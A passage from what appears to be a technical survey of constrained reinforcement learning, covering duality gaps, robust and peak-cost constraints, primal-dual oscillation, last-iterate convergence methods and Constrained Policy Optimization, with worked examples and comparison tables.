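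The gap can close again when the state is continuous. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every individual state has probability zero, both at the start and after any transition. Deterministic policies can then achieve every combination of expected reward and cost that randomized policies can, and the duality gap is zero. Suppose the agent in the fast/slow example reads a thermometer before it decides. If it goes fast only when the reading falls in the lowest 10% of its distribution, it goes fast in 10% of runs. The rule is deterministic, but noise in the reading provides the randomness that a coin flip otherwise would. Rozada and colleagues consider the condition mild for physical systems, where random disturbances are common. Passengers might still find a car that changes lanes based on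 the third decimal of a sensor reading no easier to understand than one that chooses at random.

### Policy classes that are too small

A neural network can represent only some policies, and the average of two of them may not be among these. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss when the class can imitate every policy closely. Suppose that for any policy, the class contains one whose action probabilities differ from it by a total of at most $\varepsilon$ in each state. Let $B_r$ and $B_c$ be the largest reward and cost possible in one step. If we multiply all totals by $1-\gamma$, which turns them into averages per step, the dual value $D_\theta$ of the class satisfies

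$$J^\star \ \ge\ D_\theta \ \ge\ J^\star - (B_r + \lambda_\varepsilon B_c)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J^\star$ is the best safe reward over all policies, and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the optimal multiplier when the budget is reduced by $B_c\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The best safe policy in the class satisfies the same lower bound, because some policy in the class approximates the best policy for the reduced budget closely enough to stay within the original budget. The gap within the class is therefore at most the last term.

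The discount factor matters because small errors accumulate. Suppose an agent earns 1 at each step until it takes a fatal action, and no policy in the class can bring the probability of that action below 0.05% per step. Then $\varepsilon = 0.001$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average reward per step falls from 1 to about 0.953, and the bound allows a fall of 0.1. (The paper states the bound for totals without the scaling. That cannot be right, since the total here falls from 100 to about 95.3, far more than 0.1. For totals, the last term needs another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.)

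The bound also grows with the multiplier. If $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is 3 and costs go up to 1 per step, the same class could lose 0.4 of a possible 1 per step, which is a weak guarantee. Paternain and colleagues made the policy class coarser in their two-bridge grid world by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share one rule. The gap grew with group size, and the agent could not learn the task with the largest groups.

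They also acknowledge that many networks in use are not good imitators in this sense, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell curve over actions. It may be best for a drone facing a mast to pass on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A bell curve centred between those two directions makes flying straight at the mast the most likely action.

### The highest cost in a run

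In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study limits on the peak cost, which is the highest cost in a run. They use a small example to show that the duality gap can be large even when Slater's condition holds. At each step, the agent can stop or continue. Stopping gives a reward of 4 at zero cost and ends the run. Continuing gives a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and leads to the same choice again. The discount factor is 0.9, and the average peak cost must not exceed 0.4.

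Let $p$ be the probability of stopping, the same at every step. The peak is 0.5 if the agent continues at least once and 0 otherwise, so its average is $(1-p)/2$, and the limit requires $p \ge 0.2$. The expected reward is

$$J(p) = \frac{8-4p}{0.1+0.9p},$$

which falls as $p$ rises. The best safe choice is $p = 0.2$, with a reward of about 25.7. Always stopping has a peak of 0, well under the limit, so Slater's condition holds.

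The curve $J(p)$ is convex and the average peak is linear in $p$, so for any multiplier $\lambda$ the best score is at one of the two endpoints, never at $p = 0.2$. Always continuing scores $80 - 0.1\lambda$ and always stopping scores $4 + 0.4\lambda$. These are equal at $\lambda = 152$ (the paper mistakenly has a minus sign there), where the dual value is 64.8, about two and a half times the return of the best safe policy.

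Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute the gap to the maximum in the constraint, which makes the problem nonconvex in the occupancy measure. But the gap closes if the agent can remember whether it has already continued. Once it has, the peak is 0.5, and continuing again does not raise it. An agent with this memory can stop with probability 0.2 at the first step and otherwise continue forever. Its average peak is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and its expected reward is $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 80 = 64.8$, which equals the dual value. An agent without memory has to risk stopping at every step, so it loses most of the reward without making the run any safer.

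The limit still applies to the average across runs, and 80% of runs under this policy peak at 0.5. If designers want every run to stay below 0.4, the agent must always stop, which earns it 4.

### Environments that designers do not know exactly

The robust problem of Ma and colleagues asks for the best worst-case reward, subject to a limit that must also hold in the worst case. Their two-state example fits a robot that earns 1 for each step at its workstation and needs time at a cooling station. At the workstation, the robot tries to leave with probability $x$. An attempt succeeds with probability $u$, which the designers know only to within a range, and after one step of cooling the robot returns to work. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted numbers of steps at work and at the cooling station are

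$$W = \frac{10}{1+0.9\,ux}, \qquad K = \frac{9\,ux}{1+0.9\,ux}.$$

They always add up to 10. The designers require $K$ to be at least 0.4.

Suppose $u$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The worst case for cooling is $u = 0.1$, when the robot rarely leaves, and the worst case for work is $u = 0.9$, when it leaves most often. To guarantee enough cooling, the robot needs $x \approx 0.46$, and it can then guarantee only 7.27 steps of work.

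At any price, the best score belongs either to never leaving, which guarantees 10 steps of work and no cooling, or to always trying to leave, which guarantees 5.52 steps of work and 0.83 of cooling. The two tie at a price of about 5.4, where both score 7.83. The gap is 0.56, and it shrinks to zero as the range narrows:

| Range of $u$ | Best safe worst-case work | Dual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
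| Exactly 0.5 | 9.60 | 9.60 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 9.41 | 9.47 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 9.11 | 9.27 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 7.27 | 7.83 | 0.56 |

(Ma and colleagues use other numbers and report a gap of 21/22. In their version no policy can guarantee more than about 0.22 on the constraint, and they require 1, so that problem has no safe policy. Their formulas are correct, and the table uses them.)

Convexity fails because a policy's position between two others depends on the model. With $x \approx 0.46$ and $u = 0.1$, the robot gets 48% of the cooling it would get by always trying to leave. With the same $x$ and $u = 0.9$, it loses 61% of the work it would lose by always trying. A known environment has only one model, so this mismatch cannot arise. In larger problems, the worst model can also change with the policy. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity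 Guarantees* adds that even with the Lagrange multiplier fixed, the standard step-by-step methods for robust problems do not apply, because the reward and the cost can have different worst cases.

A random choice at the start of each run also closes this gap. If the robot always tries to leave in 48% of runs and never does in the rest, it guarantees an average of 0.4 steps of cooling and 7.83 of work. Ma and colleagues discuss a 2024 proof of strong duality for robust problems that relies on such a choice, but they regard it as solving a different problem, because the agent picks a deterministic policy once per run instead of randomizing at each step. The difference matters for safety because the robot satisfies the limit on average but never cools down in 52% of runs.

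### Agents without a shared coin

A duality gap can remain when several agents randomize independently. Suppose two robots earn a reward of 1 if they enter an aisle together to lift a crate, but incur a cost of 1 if either enters, because that blocks an emergency exit. The expected cost must not exceed 0.5. If the robots share a fair coin toss and both enter on heads, the expected reward and expected cost are both 0.5, and the reward equals the dual value. If they randomize independently, one robot often enters alone and blocks the exit without lifting the crate. Their best policy is then for each to enter with probability 0.29, which gives an expected reward of only 0.086.

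Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove that strong duality can fail in these games. In a potential game, a single function, the potential, measures how much each agent gains or loses by changing its own policy. Examples include teams with a common reward and some models of traffic. Maximizing the potential over the safe policies gives a Nash policy, one that no agent can improve by a safe change of its own. Replacing the constraints with penalties gives an ordinary potential game, for which good algorithms exist, but Alatur and colleagues show that the dual solution may be unsafe.

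The crate example illustrates their explanation. A team with a common reward can treat its joint action as the action of one large agent, and strong duality holds for that agent. But the solution is a distribution over joint actions, which may not split into independent policies for the team's members.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) states a strong duality theorem for teams whose members randomize independently. The crate problem appears to meet the theorem's assumptions but has a duality gap of 0.41, so the theorem probably requires a shared source of randomness. In practice, a random signal that every agent can see would be enough.

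Alatur and colleagues avoid Lagrange multipliers by letting the agents take turns. Starting from a safe joint policy, each agent solves its own CMDP while the others hold their policies fixed, and the team adopts the change that helps the most. Every intermediate policy is safe, and the process ends close to a Nash policy, but that policy may not be the best one. If both robots start by staying out of the aisle, neither gains by entering alone, so both stay out and get no reward.

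### A chance constraint with no gap

Tossing a coin at the start of each run to choose between two policies works the same way for chance constraints as for expected costs, although chance constraints look harder. If one policy fails in 2% of runs and the other in 4%, choosing with a fair coin gives a failure rate of 3%. The failure probability is therefore linear in the mixture weights, and the only remaining question is whether the agent can achieve the same result without the toss.

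*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) proves strong duality for a limit on the probability that an infinitely long run ever becomes unsafe. As with the flag described earlier, the paper enlarges the state so that only the first unsafe step adds to a running total, which turns the chance constraint into a limit on the expected total. The state also includes the current discount weight $\gamma^t$, because later steps are discounted in the performance objective but not in the failure probability.

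The paper also gives an algorithm that alternates between solving the problem with the current Lagrange multiplier and updating the multiplier. It shows that the algorithm converges to a safe and optimal deterministic policy on the enlarged state. Some safety constraints on runs of unlimited length are impossible to meet. If every policy has at least a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, every run eventually fails with probability 1. A safe policy exists only if the probability of a first failure falls fast enough over time.

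Some chance constraints remain hard even when the duality gap is zero. For example, limiting how often a run's total cost exceeds a budget still requires a state that tracks the cost so far.

### Methods that do without strong duality

When the duality gap is positive and randomizing at the start is unacceptable, designers can drop the multiplier and work on the constrained problem directly. Researchers have developed three such methods for robust constraints.

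Ma and colleagues use rectification, which checks at each iteration whether the current policy violates a limit by more than a small tolerance. If it does, the next update reduces that violation; otherwise, the update improves the reward. The algorithm also keeps the best acceptable policy found so far, because the current policy can oscillate around the boundary. After $T$ iterations, the expected loss of reward is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T} + c$, where $c$ measures how far apart the possible environments are, and the tolerance is of the same order. More training does not shrink $c$. An earlier version of the paper left this term out, an error that public comments exposed. The duality gap comes from the same uncertainty about the environment, so the guarantee is weakest in the problems where Lagrange multipliers work least well.

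The epigraph form turns the reward into another constraint. For a target $\tau$, the algorithm looks for the policy with the smallest value of

$$\max\{\,\tau - J(\pi),\ C(\pi) - d\,\}.$$

If this value is zero or less, some safe policy reaches the target, and the algorithm tries a higher one. Otherwise it tries a lower one. For the delivery robot with three policies, a target of 7 leaves a shortfall of at least 1 whichever policy it uses, but the medium policy meets a target of 6 exactly. The search therefore finds the policy that no Lagrange multiplier selects. The highest reachable target is by definition the best safe reward, so there is no duality gap if the algorithm can solve the problem for each target. Kitamura and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2025. According to *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs*, the method's weakness is its binary search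 over targets, which is slow and can go wrong when estimates of the policy's value are noisy.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs* replaces the search with a single problem. It writes the objective as a loss $\ell(\pi)$ that is never negative, divides it by a large number $M$, and minimizes

$$\max\{\,\ell(\pi)/M,\ C(\pi) - d\,\}.$$

While a policy is clearly over budget, the second term is larger and the algorithm reduces the cost. Once the policy is safe, only the loss counts. If the delivery robot's loss is 10 minus the reward and $M = 100$, the careful, medium and fast policies score 0.06, 0.04 and 1, so the medium policy is again the best, with the lowest score.

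When policies vary continuously, the solution usually exceeds the budget slightly, because the maximum of the two terms is smallest where they are equal. In the cooling example with $M = 100$, the robot guarantees 0.374 steps of cooling instead of the required 0.4. It also guarantees 7.41 steps of work, more than any safe policy can. The theorem limits the violation to $\varepsilon$ if $M = 2/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon)$. Here that limit is 0.2, much larger than the actual violation of 0.026. Raising the requirement to 0.4273 before solving gives the best safe policy exactly, but designers would have to know how much to raise it.

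The guarantees compare as follows. The iteration counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Loss of reward | Violation | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectification | $\varepsilon$, plus a term of order $c$ | $\varepsilon$, plus a term of order $c$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Epigraph form with binary search | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Single maximum | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
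| Single maximum, known margin $\xi$ | $\varepsilon$ | None | $1/(\xi^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

The zero-violation guarantee in the last row requires more than Slater's condition, because the optimal policy itself, not just some policy, must stay below the budget by $\xi$. The delivery robot's careful policy would meet this requirement if it were the best safe policy. In the cooling example, the best policy uses the whole allowance, so the guarantee does not apply.

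In four small test environments, the single-maximum method ran about two to six times as fast as the epigraph method. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the same replacement for peak costs. They prove the same kind of bound on the violation for an optimal solution, but don't prove that training finds one. They tested their method on HalfCheetah with a limit on joint torque, and varied gravity randomly during training. All the methods they compared were safe during training. When they changed how much gravity varied, their method's policy kept its peak cost below the threshold of 0.1 and earned the highest return.

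## Getting a safe policy back from the optimal multipliers

A zero duality gap means that the optimal multiplier gives the reward of the best safe policy, but it doesn't identify a policy that earns it. In the fast/slow example, where the budget is 0.1, the agent should go fast with probability $q = 0.1$. At the optimal multiplier of 1, "always fast" ties with that policy, although it uses ten times the budget. With any lower multiplier the agent always goes fast, and with any higher one it never does.

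Several policies often tie for the maximum of the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that the optimal safe policies are always among these maximizers, but unsafe policies can be too. At least one maximizer is always deterministic. If every optimal safe policy has to randomize, a deterministic maximizer either breaks the safety limit or earns less reward than the optimal safe policies.

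### How the primal-dual algorithm oscillates

Designers rarely know the optimal multiplier in advance, so they search for it while they train the policy. The primal-dual algorithm starts with a multiplier $\lambda_0$, usually 0, and repeats two steps:

1. Find a policy $\pi_t$ that maximizes the reward minus $\lambda_t$ times the cost.
2. Raise the multiplier if $\pi_t$ is over budget and lower it if $\pi_t$ is under budget:

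$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,(C(\pi_t) - d)\}.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier reacts. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, solve the first step exactly in a model they estimate from samples. Many practical methods improve the policy only a little before updating the multiplier.

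With exact solutions and $\eta = 0.3$, the fast/slow example runs as follows.

| Iterations | Multiplier | Policy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0, 0.27, 0.54, 0.81 | Always fast | 1 |
| 5 to 7 | 1.08, 1.05, 1.02 | Never fast | 0 |
| 8 | 0.99 | Always fast | 1 |
| 9 to 17 | Falls from 1.26 to 1.02 | Never fast | 0 |
| 18 | 0.99 | Always fast | 1 |

From iteration 8 onwards, one fast iteration alternates with nine slow ones, so the average cost over each cycle is exactly 0.1, although no single iteration has that cost. As long as the multiplier never hits zero, it equals $\eta$ times the total excess cost so far. Here the multiplier never exceeds 1.26, so the total excess never exceeds 4.2. The average cost falls from 0.14 after 100 iterations to 0.104 after 1,000.

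A smaller step size makes the multiplier swing less, but the policy still jumps between always fast and never fast. The smaller step also prolongs the unsafe start. With $\eta = 0.03$, the policy is fast for the first 38 iterations instead of the first four.

Taking small policy steps doesn't remove the problem. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, tested a standard primal-dual method on a choice between two actions, where one earns the reward and the agent must take the other at least 70% of the time, and the policy kept oscillating. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace constraint violations during training to such oscillation and overshoot. In control engineering terms, the usual update is integral control, because the multiplier responds only to accumulated excess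 cost. They add terms that respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, which damps the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

Damping can work when the policy changes gradually. If the agent solves the first step exactly, as in the table, a better controller doesn't help, because every multiplier other than 1 still gives "always" or "never".

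### What the theorems cover and what designers deploy

Buckley and colleagues prove that after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, the average reward of the iterates is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and their average cost is at most $\varepsilon$ over budget, both measured in the estimated model. The theorem applies to a mixture policy, which picks one of the iterates at random. Lu and colleagues point out that in practice people normally use the final policy instead. In the table, stopping after iteration 17 gives a policy that never goes fast, and stopping one iteration later gives one that always does.

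Designers who use the mixture still have to decide how often to draw from it. If they draw one iterate and install it permanently, there is about a 10% chance that the system goes fast on every run. Drawing a new iterate for each run keeps the average over runs at about 0.1, but it requires storing all the iterates, which takes a lot of memory when each is a neural network.

Averages also hide harm during training. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues observe that the existing bounds for primal-dual algorithms let slack in one round cancel a violation in another. In the fast/slow example, the net excess after 1,000 iterations is 4, but the 104 fast iterations exceed their budgets by a total of 93.6. Counted without cancellation, the total violation grows in proportion to the number of iterations. Müller and colleagues give the first primal-dual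 algorithm for which this total provably grows more slowly. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves a bound without cancellation for an agent that repeatedly chooses between controllers.

The same difficulty arises in supervised learning with constraints. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) proves its guarantee for a model drawn at random from the iterates. The guarantee no longer holds when the algorithm alternates small updates of the model and the multiplier, although alternating worked well in the paper's experiments. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) warns that the last iterate need not be the best one. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) gives conditions on the model's capacity and the objective's curvature under which a single iterate is good enough. Curvature helps because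 it can give each multiplier a unique best response. The linear program of a CMDP has no curvature, so ties between policies are to be expected.

### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show with a small example that no choice of weights can replace a constraint. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. An optimal policy is to choose between the two available actions with a fair coin toss at every step, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

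Suppose the designers instead give the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in region 1 and $\lambda_2$ for each step in region 2.

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. That leaves only half for two regions that need two thirds between them.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent settles in that region and stays.
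- If one weight is 1 and the other is lower, the agent has no reason to keep visiting the region with the lower weight.
- If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives no information about which one to choose.

The primal-dual algorithm switches between three behaviours: shuttling between the base and the regions, staying in region 1 and staying in region 2. If the agent splits its visits evenly between the regions while shuttling, weighting the behaviours 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 gives the required averages. How the agent combines the behaviours matters a great deal.

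| Method of combining | Time at base | Time in each region | Does a single long run meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one behaviour at the start of each run | 33% on average | 33% on average | Never |
| Average the action probabilities in each state | 45% | 27% | No |
| Average the occupancy measures | 33% | 33% | Yes, in the long run |

If the policy is drawn at random once, at the start of each run, two thirds of runs spend a quarter of their time in each region, and the rest reach one region and stay there. Every run fails, although the average over runs is exactly right. Averaging the policies' occupancy measures instead recovers the policy that flips a fair coin at every step. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues mention averaging policies as an alternative to their own method, but this works only with occupancy measures, because averaging action probabilities leaves each region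 six percentage points short. They also note that the average of many neural network policies is hard to represent without storing them all.

### Keeping the multiplier running after training

Their remedy is to let the agent switch behaviours while it is in use. During training, the multipliers are part of the agent's state, and it learns the best response to each of their possible values. Once deployed, it updates them after every block of $T_0$ steps:

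$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(\text{required share of time in region } i - \text{share in the last block})\}.$$

The multiplier tracks how far behind the agent is. When the agent has spent too little time in region 1, $\lambda_1$ rises above 1, and the agent goes there and stays until the balance improves.

The theorem guarantees that in the long run the agent meets every requirement with probability 1. Its expected reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far the scores from one step can be from the requirements. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, exact best responses and blocks whose averages are unbiased estimates of each policy's long-run average. Short blocks can violate the last assumption because each one starts wherever the previous one ended. A second version allows some bias if the blocks are long enough, but it requires a further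 technical condition and adds a small loss of reward.

Unlike an expected-cost limit, this guarantee covers each run separately, but it holds only over an infinite horizon. The update rule also limits the shortfall in a finite run. If the multiplier starts at zero, the agent is never more than $T_0\lambda_i/\eta$ steps behind at the end of a block. In the monitoring experiment, with blocks of 10 steps and $\eta = 0.5$, a multiplier of 1 allows a shortfall of up to 20 steps. That is 0.2% of the agent's time after 10,000 steps and 2% after 1,000, but it would be 40% in a task that ends after 50.

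When the constraint limits harm, the method allows unsafe periods as long as safer ones make up for them. After the start-up phase, an agent that faced the fast/slow choice repeatedly would go fast on every tenth decision. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state, which can prevent an action that would exceed the budget, whereas a multiplier only penalizes it.

An ordinary primal-dual method run online would also meet the requirements on average, but more slowly. In one experiment, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy had to relearn how to stay in the region and did not switch until about 390,000, while the shortfall kept growing. An agent trained with the multiplier in its state can switch immediately.

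Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested their method in a square area where the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The requirements took up only half the agent's time and the task had no other reward to maximize, so the test doesn't measure how much reward the method gives up to satisfy constraints. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the idea to teams whose members agree on the multipliers by exchanging messages. With a fixed step size, the average multiplier stays near the optimal value but doesn't converge to it.

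### Making the last policy converge

Another approach changes the algorithm so that the policy itself settles down. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, analyse two ways of doing this. The first adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions, and a quadratic term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. For the fast/slow example, the Lagrangian becomes

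$$L_\tau(q,\lambda) = q - \lambda\,(q - 0.1) + \tau H(q) + \frac{\tau}{2}\lambda^2,$$

where $H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$ is the entropy and $\tau$ sets the strength of both terms. The agent chooses $q$ to maximize this expression and the algorithm chooses $\lambda$ to minimize it. The best response to a multiplier is now unique:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}.$$

The probability $q$ of going fast now falls smoothly as $\lambda$ rises past 1, so the policy no longer has to jump. The policy and multiplier converge to within a small distance of a single solution, and this distance shrinks with the step size. But that solution is biased. Minimizing over $\lambda$ gives $q = 0.1 + \tau\lambda$, so the cost exceeds the budget of 0.1 by $\tau\lambda$. With $\tau = 0.1$ the agent goes fast 21% of the time, more than twice the budget, and with $\tau = 0.01$ it does so 11% of the time.

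The violation comes from the quadratic term. The entropy bonus alone would leave $q$ at exactly 0.1 here, but it can reduce reward elsewhere. With $\tau = 0.1$, an agent choosing between two harmless actions worth 1 and 0.9 takes the worse one 27% of the time. Lu and colleagues give the two terms separate weights and prove that, in general, once the multiplier has converged, the remaining violation is at most proportional to the quadratic weight and the remaining loss of reward is at most proportional to the entropy weight.

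Ding and colleagues show that a smaller budget can remove the violation if the regularization is weak enough. With $\tau = 0.01$, a budget of about 0.09 produces a policy whose cost is exactly 0.1. With $\tau = 0.1$, the necessary budget would be negative. But weak regularization slows convergence. The method needs about $1/\varepsilon^6$ iterations to bring both the violation and the loss of reward below $\varepsilon$.

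Their second method, an optimistic one, predicts where the policy and multiplier will move at each iteration, then updates both using gradients at the predicted point. In the fast/slow example, ordinary updates make $q$ and $\lambda$ circle around the solution, and the prediction makes them spiral inward. The method uses no regularization, so it has no bias. The number of iterations grows only with $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$, but it depends on constants that Lu and colleagues describe as potentially unbounded. The proof requires that all optimal policies have the same state visitation frequencies and that runs can start in any state.

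Lu and colleagues update the multiplier with both kinds of regularization and then solve for the policy using the multiplier's last value. They need neither of those two conditions and allow several constraints. The table compares the methods, leaving out constants and, except in the second row, logarithmic factors.

| Method | Iterations or policy updates for an error of $\varepsilon$ | Conditions besides Slater's |
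|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | Analysed for one constraint |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ | Unique optimal state frequencies, any state can be a starting state |
| Müller and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | Runs of fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per multiplier update | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | None |
| The same, with a good initial policy | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | None |
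| Lu and colleagues, policy almost solved each time | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | None |

(Lu and colleagues list the regularized method of Ding and colleagues as also requiring that runs can start in any state, but the theorem by Ding and colleagues does not include this condition.)

The last row matches the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate for mixtures, so a guarantee for a single policy need not take many more iterations. These rates apply to problems small enough to store the policy as a table, and the main theorems also require exact evaluations of each policy. Both groups extend their results to a simple class of policies for larger problems, with an added error when that class is too limited.

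The experiments are small as well. In a test by Ding and colleagues, the unregularized method ended with a policy that broke the constraint, while their own two methods ended with safe policies. The regularized one earned slightly less reward. Stooke and colleagues' method did not oscillate but earned much less than the others, though all four used the same step size, which may not have suited it. Lu and colleagues' method converged faster than five others on two tasks with 21 and 25 states. They chose each method's settings so that its final policy was within 0.001 of meeting the constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how often the methods end up unsafe when nobody has checked the settings.

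## Linearizing the constraint at each policy update

A primal-dual method can leave the policy violating the constraint for long stretches of training. Another family of methods imposes a linear approximation of the constraint at every update, using its tangent at the current policy. Each update solves the resulting small convex problem and moves the policy to the solution. The tangent is accurate only near the current policy, so whether the next policy is safe depends on how far the update moves and which way the constraint curves.

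### Which way a tangent errs

For a limit $g(x) \le 0$ and a current point $x_k$, the linearized limit is

$$g(x_k) + g'(x_k)\,(x - x_k) \le 0.$$

A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so every point that meets the true limit also meets the linearized one. The linearization is then an outer relaxation, and its solutions may be unsafe. A concave function lies on or below its tangents, which makes the linearization a conservative approximation. (Keep-out zones, which the next section covers, are of this second kind.)

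The constraint $x^2 - 1 \le 0$ allows $x$ between −1 and 1. Replacing the left side with its tangent at 0.5 allows every $x$ up to 1.25, including all negative numbers, though $x^2 - 1$ is 0.56 at 1.25. The tangent at 0 is flat and allows any $x$. In the concave case $\sqrt{x} - 1 \le 0$, the constraint allows $x$ between 0 and 1, but the tangent at 0.25 allows only values up to 0.75.

Repeating the linearization reduces the error. If the goal is to maximize $x$ subject to $x^2 \le 1$, starting from 0.5, the successive solutions are 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003. They converge quickly to the optimum of 1, but each one violates the constraint. Limiting the length of each step helps, because the linearization error here is exactly the square of the step. With steps of at most 0.1, the violation could never exceed 0.01.

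The crash probability $p_1p_2$ in the two-decision task curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Suppose the current policy is $(0.2, 0.2)$, which crashes with probability 0.04, and the budget is 0.1. The linearized constraint is $p_1 + p_2 \le 0.7$. It admits $(0.35, 0.35)$, which crashes with probability 0.1225, and rules out $(0.8, 0.1)$, which crashes with probability 0.08.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

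The best-known method of this kind comes from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, CPO, starts from an exact formula for the cost of a new policy $\pi$ in terms of the current one, $\pi_k$:

$$C(\pi) = C(\pi_k) + \sum_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{1-\gamma} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A_C(s,a).$$

The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi_k$, compared with following $\pi_k$ from the start. The distribution $d_\pi$ gives the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in each state. Measuring it would require running every candidate policy, so CPO substitutes the current policy's distribution, $d_{\pi_k}$, for which it already has data. This gives a surrogate cost, and CPO builds a surrogate for the reward in the same way.

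The surrogates are reliable only for policies close to $\pi_k$, so CPO also requires the new policy to stay in a trust region, where its average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi_k$ is at most $\delta$. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the average is over the states that $\pi_k$ visits.

For a neural network with thousands of parameters, even this problem is too hard to solve directly. CPO linearizes both surrogates in the parameters and replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic function. If $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters, the update solves

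$$\max_\Delta\ j^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top \Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta.$$

Here $j$ and $b$ are the gradients of the reward and the cost, $c = C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess over the budget $d$, and the matrix $H$ describes how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. The problem is convex, and with a single cost it has an explicit solution.

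1. Run the current policy and estimate $j$, $b$, $c$ and $H$ from the data.
2. If some step in the trust region meets the linearized limit, compute the best one.
3. Otherwise, take a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the linearized cost as much as the trust region allows.
4. Shorten the step until the new policy meets the limits on the surrogate cost and the KL divergence, as estimated from the same data. This is the line search.

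CPO recomputes the cost multiplier at each update, so the multiplier does not lag, as a primal-dual multiplier can, when the agent learns a more dangerous behaviour.

### A bound far above the budget

Achiam and colleagues prove that if the update solves the surrogate problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon = \max_s \Big|\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{k+1}}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

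Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose a single action. With a trust region of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the last term is $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the cost can exceed the budget by up to 140 under the theorem. When each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so this bound doesn't exclude any policy. Reducing the 140 to 1 with the same $\epsilon$ would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller. In the paper's experiments, the discount factor was 0.995, which raises the term to about $5{,}630\,\epsilon$, and the budgets were between 0.1 and 10.

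Achiam and colleagues also describe a conservative update that keeps every policy within the budget if the first one is safe. It adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost and compares the total with the budget. They expected its steps to be too small to be practical when the discount factor is close to 1, so CPO omits the error term and relies on the trust region.

CPO did much better in simulation than the bound suggests. The robots had to run in a circle without leaving a narrow safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit, whereas a primal-dual method with the same trust region went well over it when a four-legged robot learned to run. In most tasks, the cost that CPO limited included a penalty for the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon, which gave it a safety margin. Without this penalty, CPO came close to meeting the limit,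 but less reliably.

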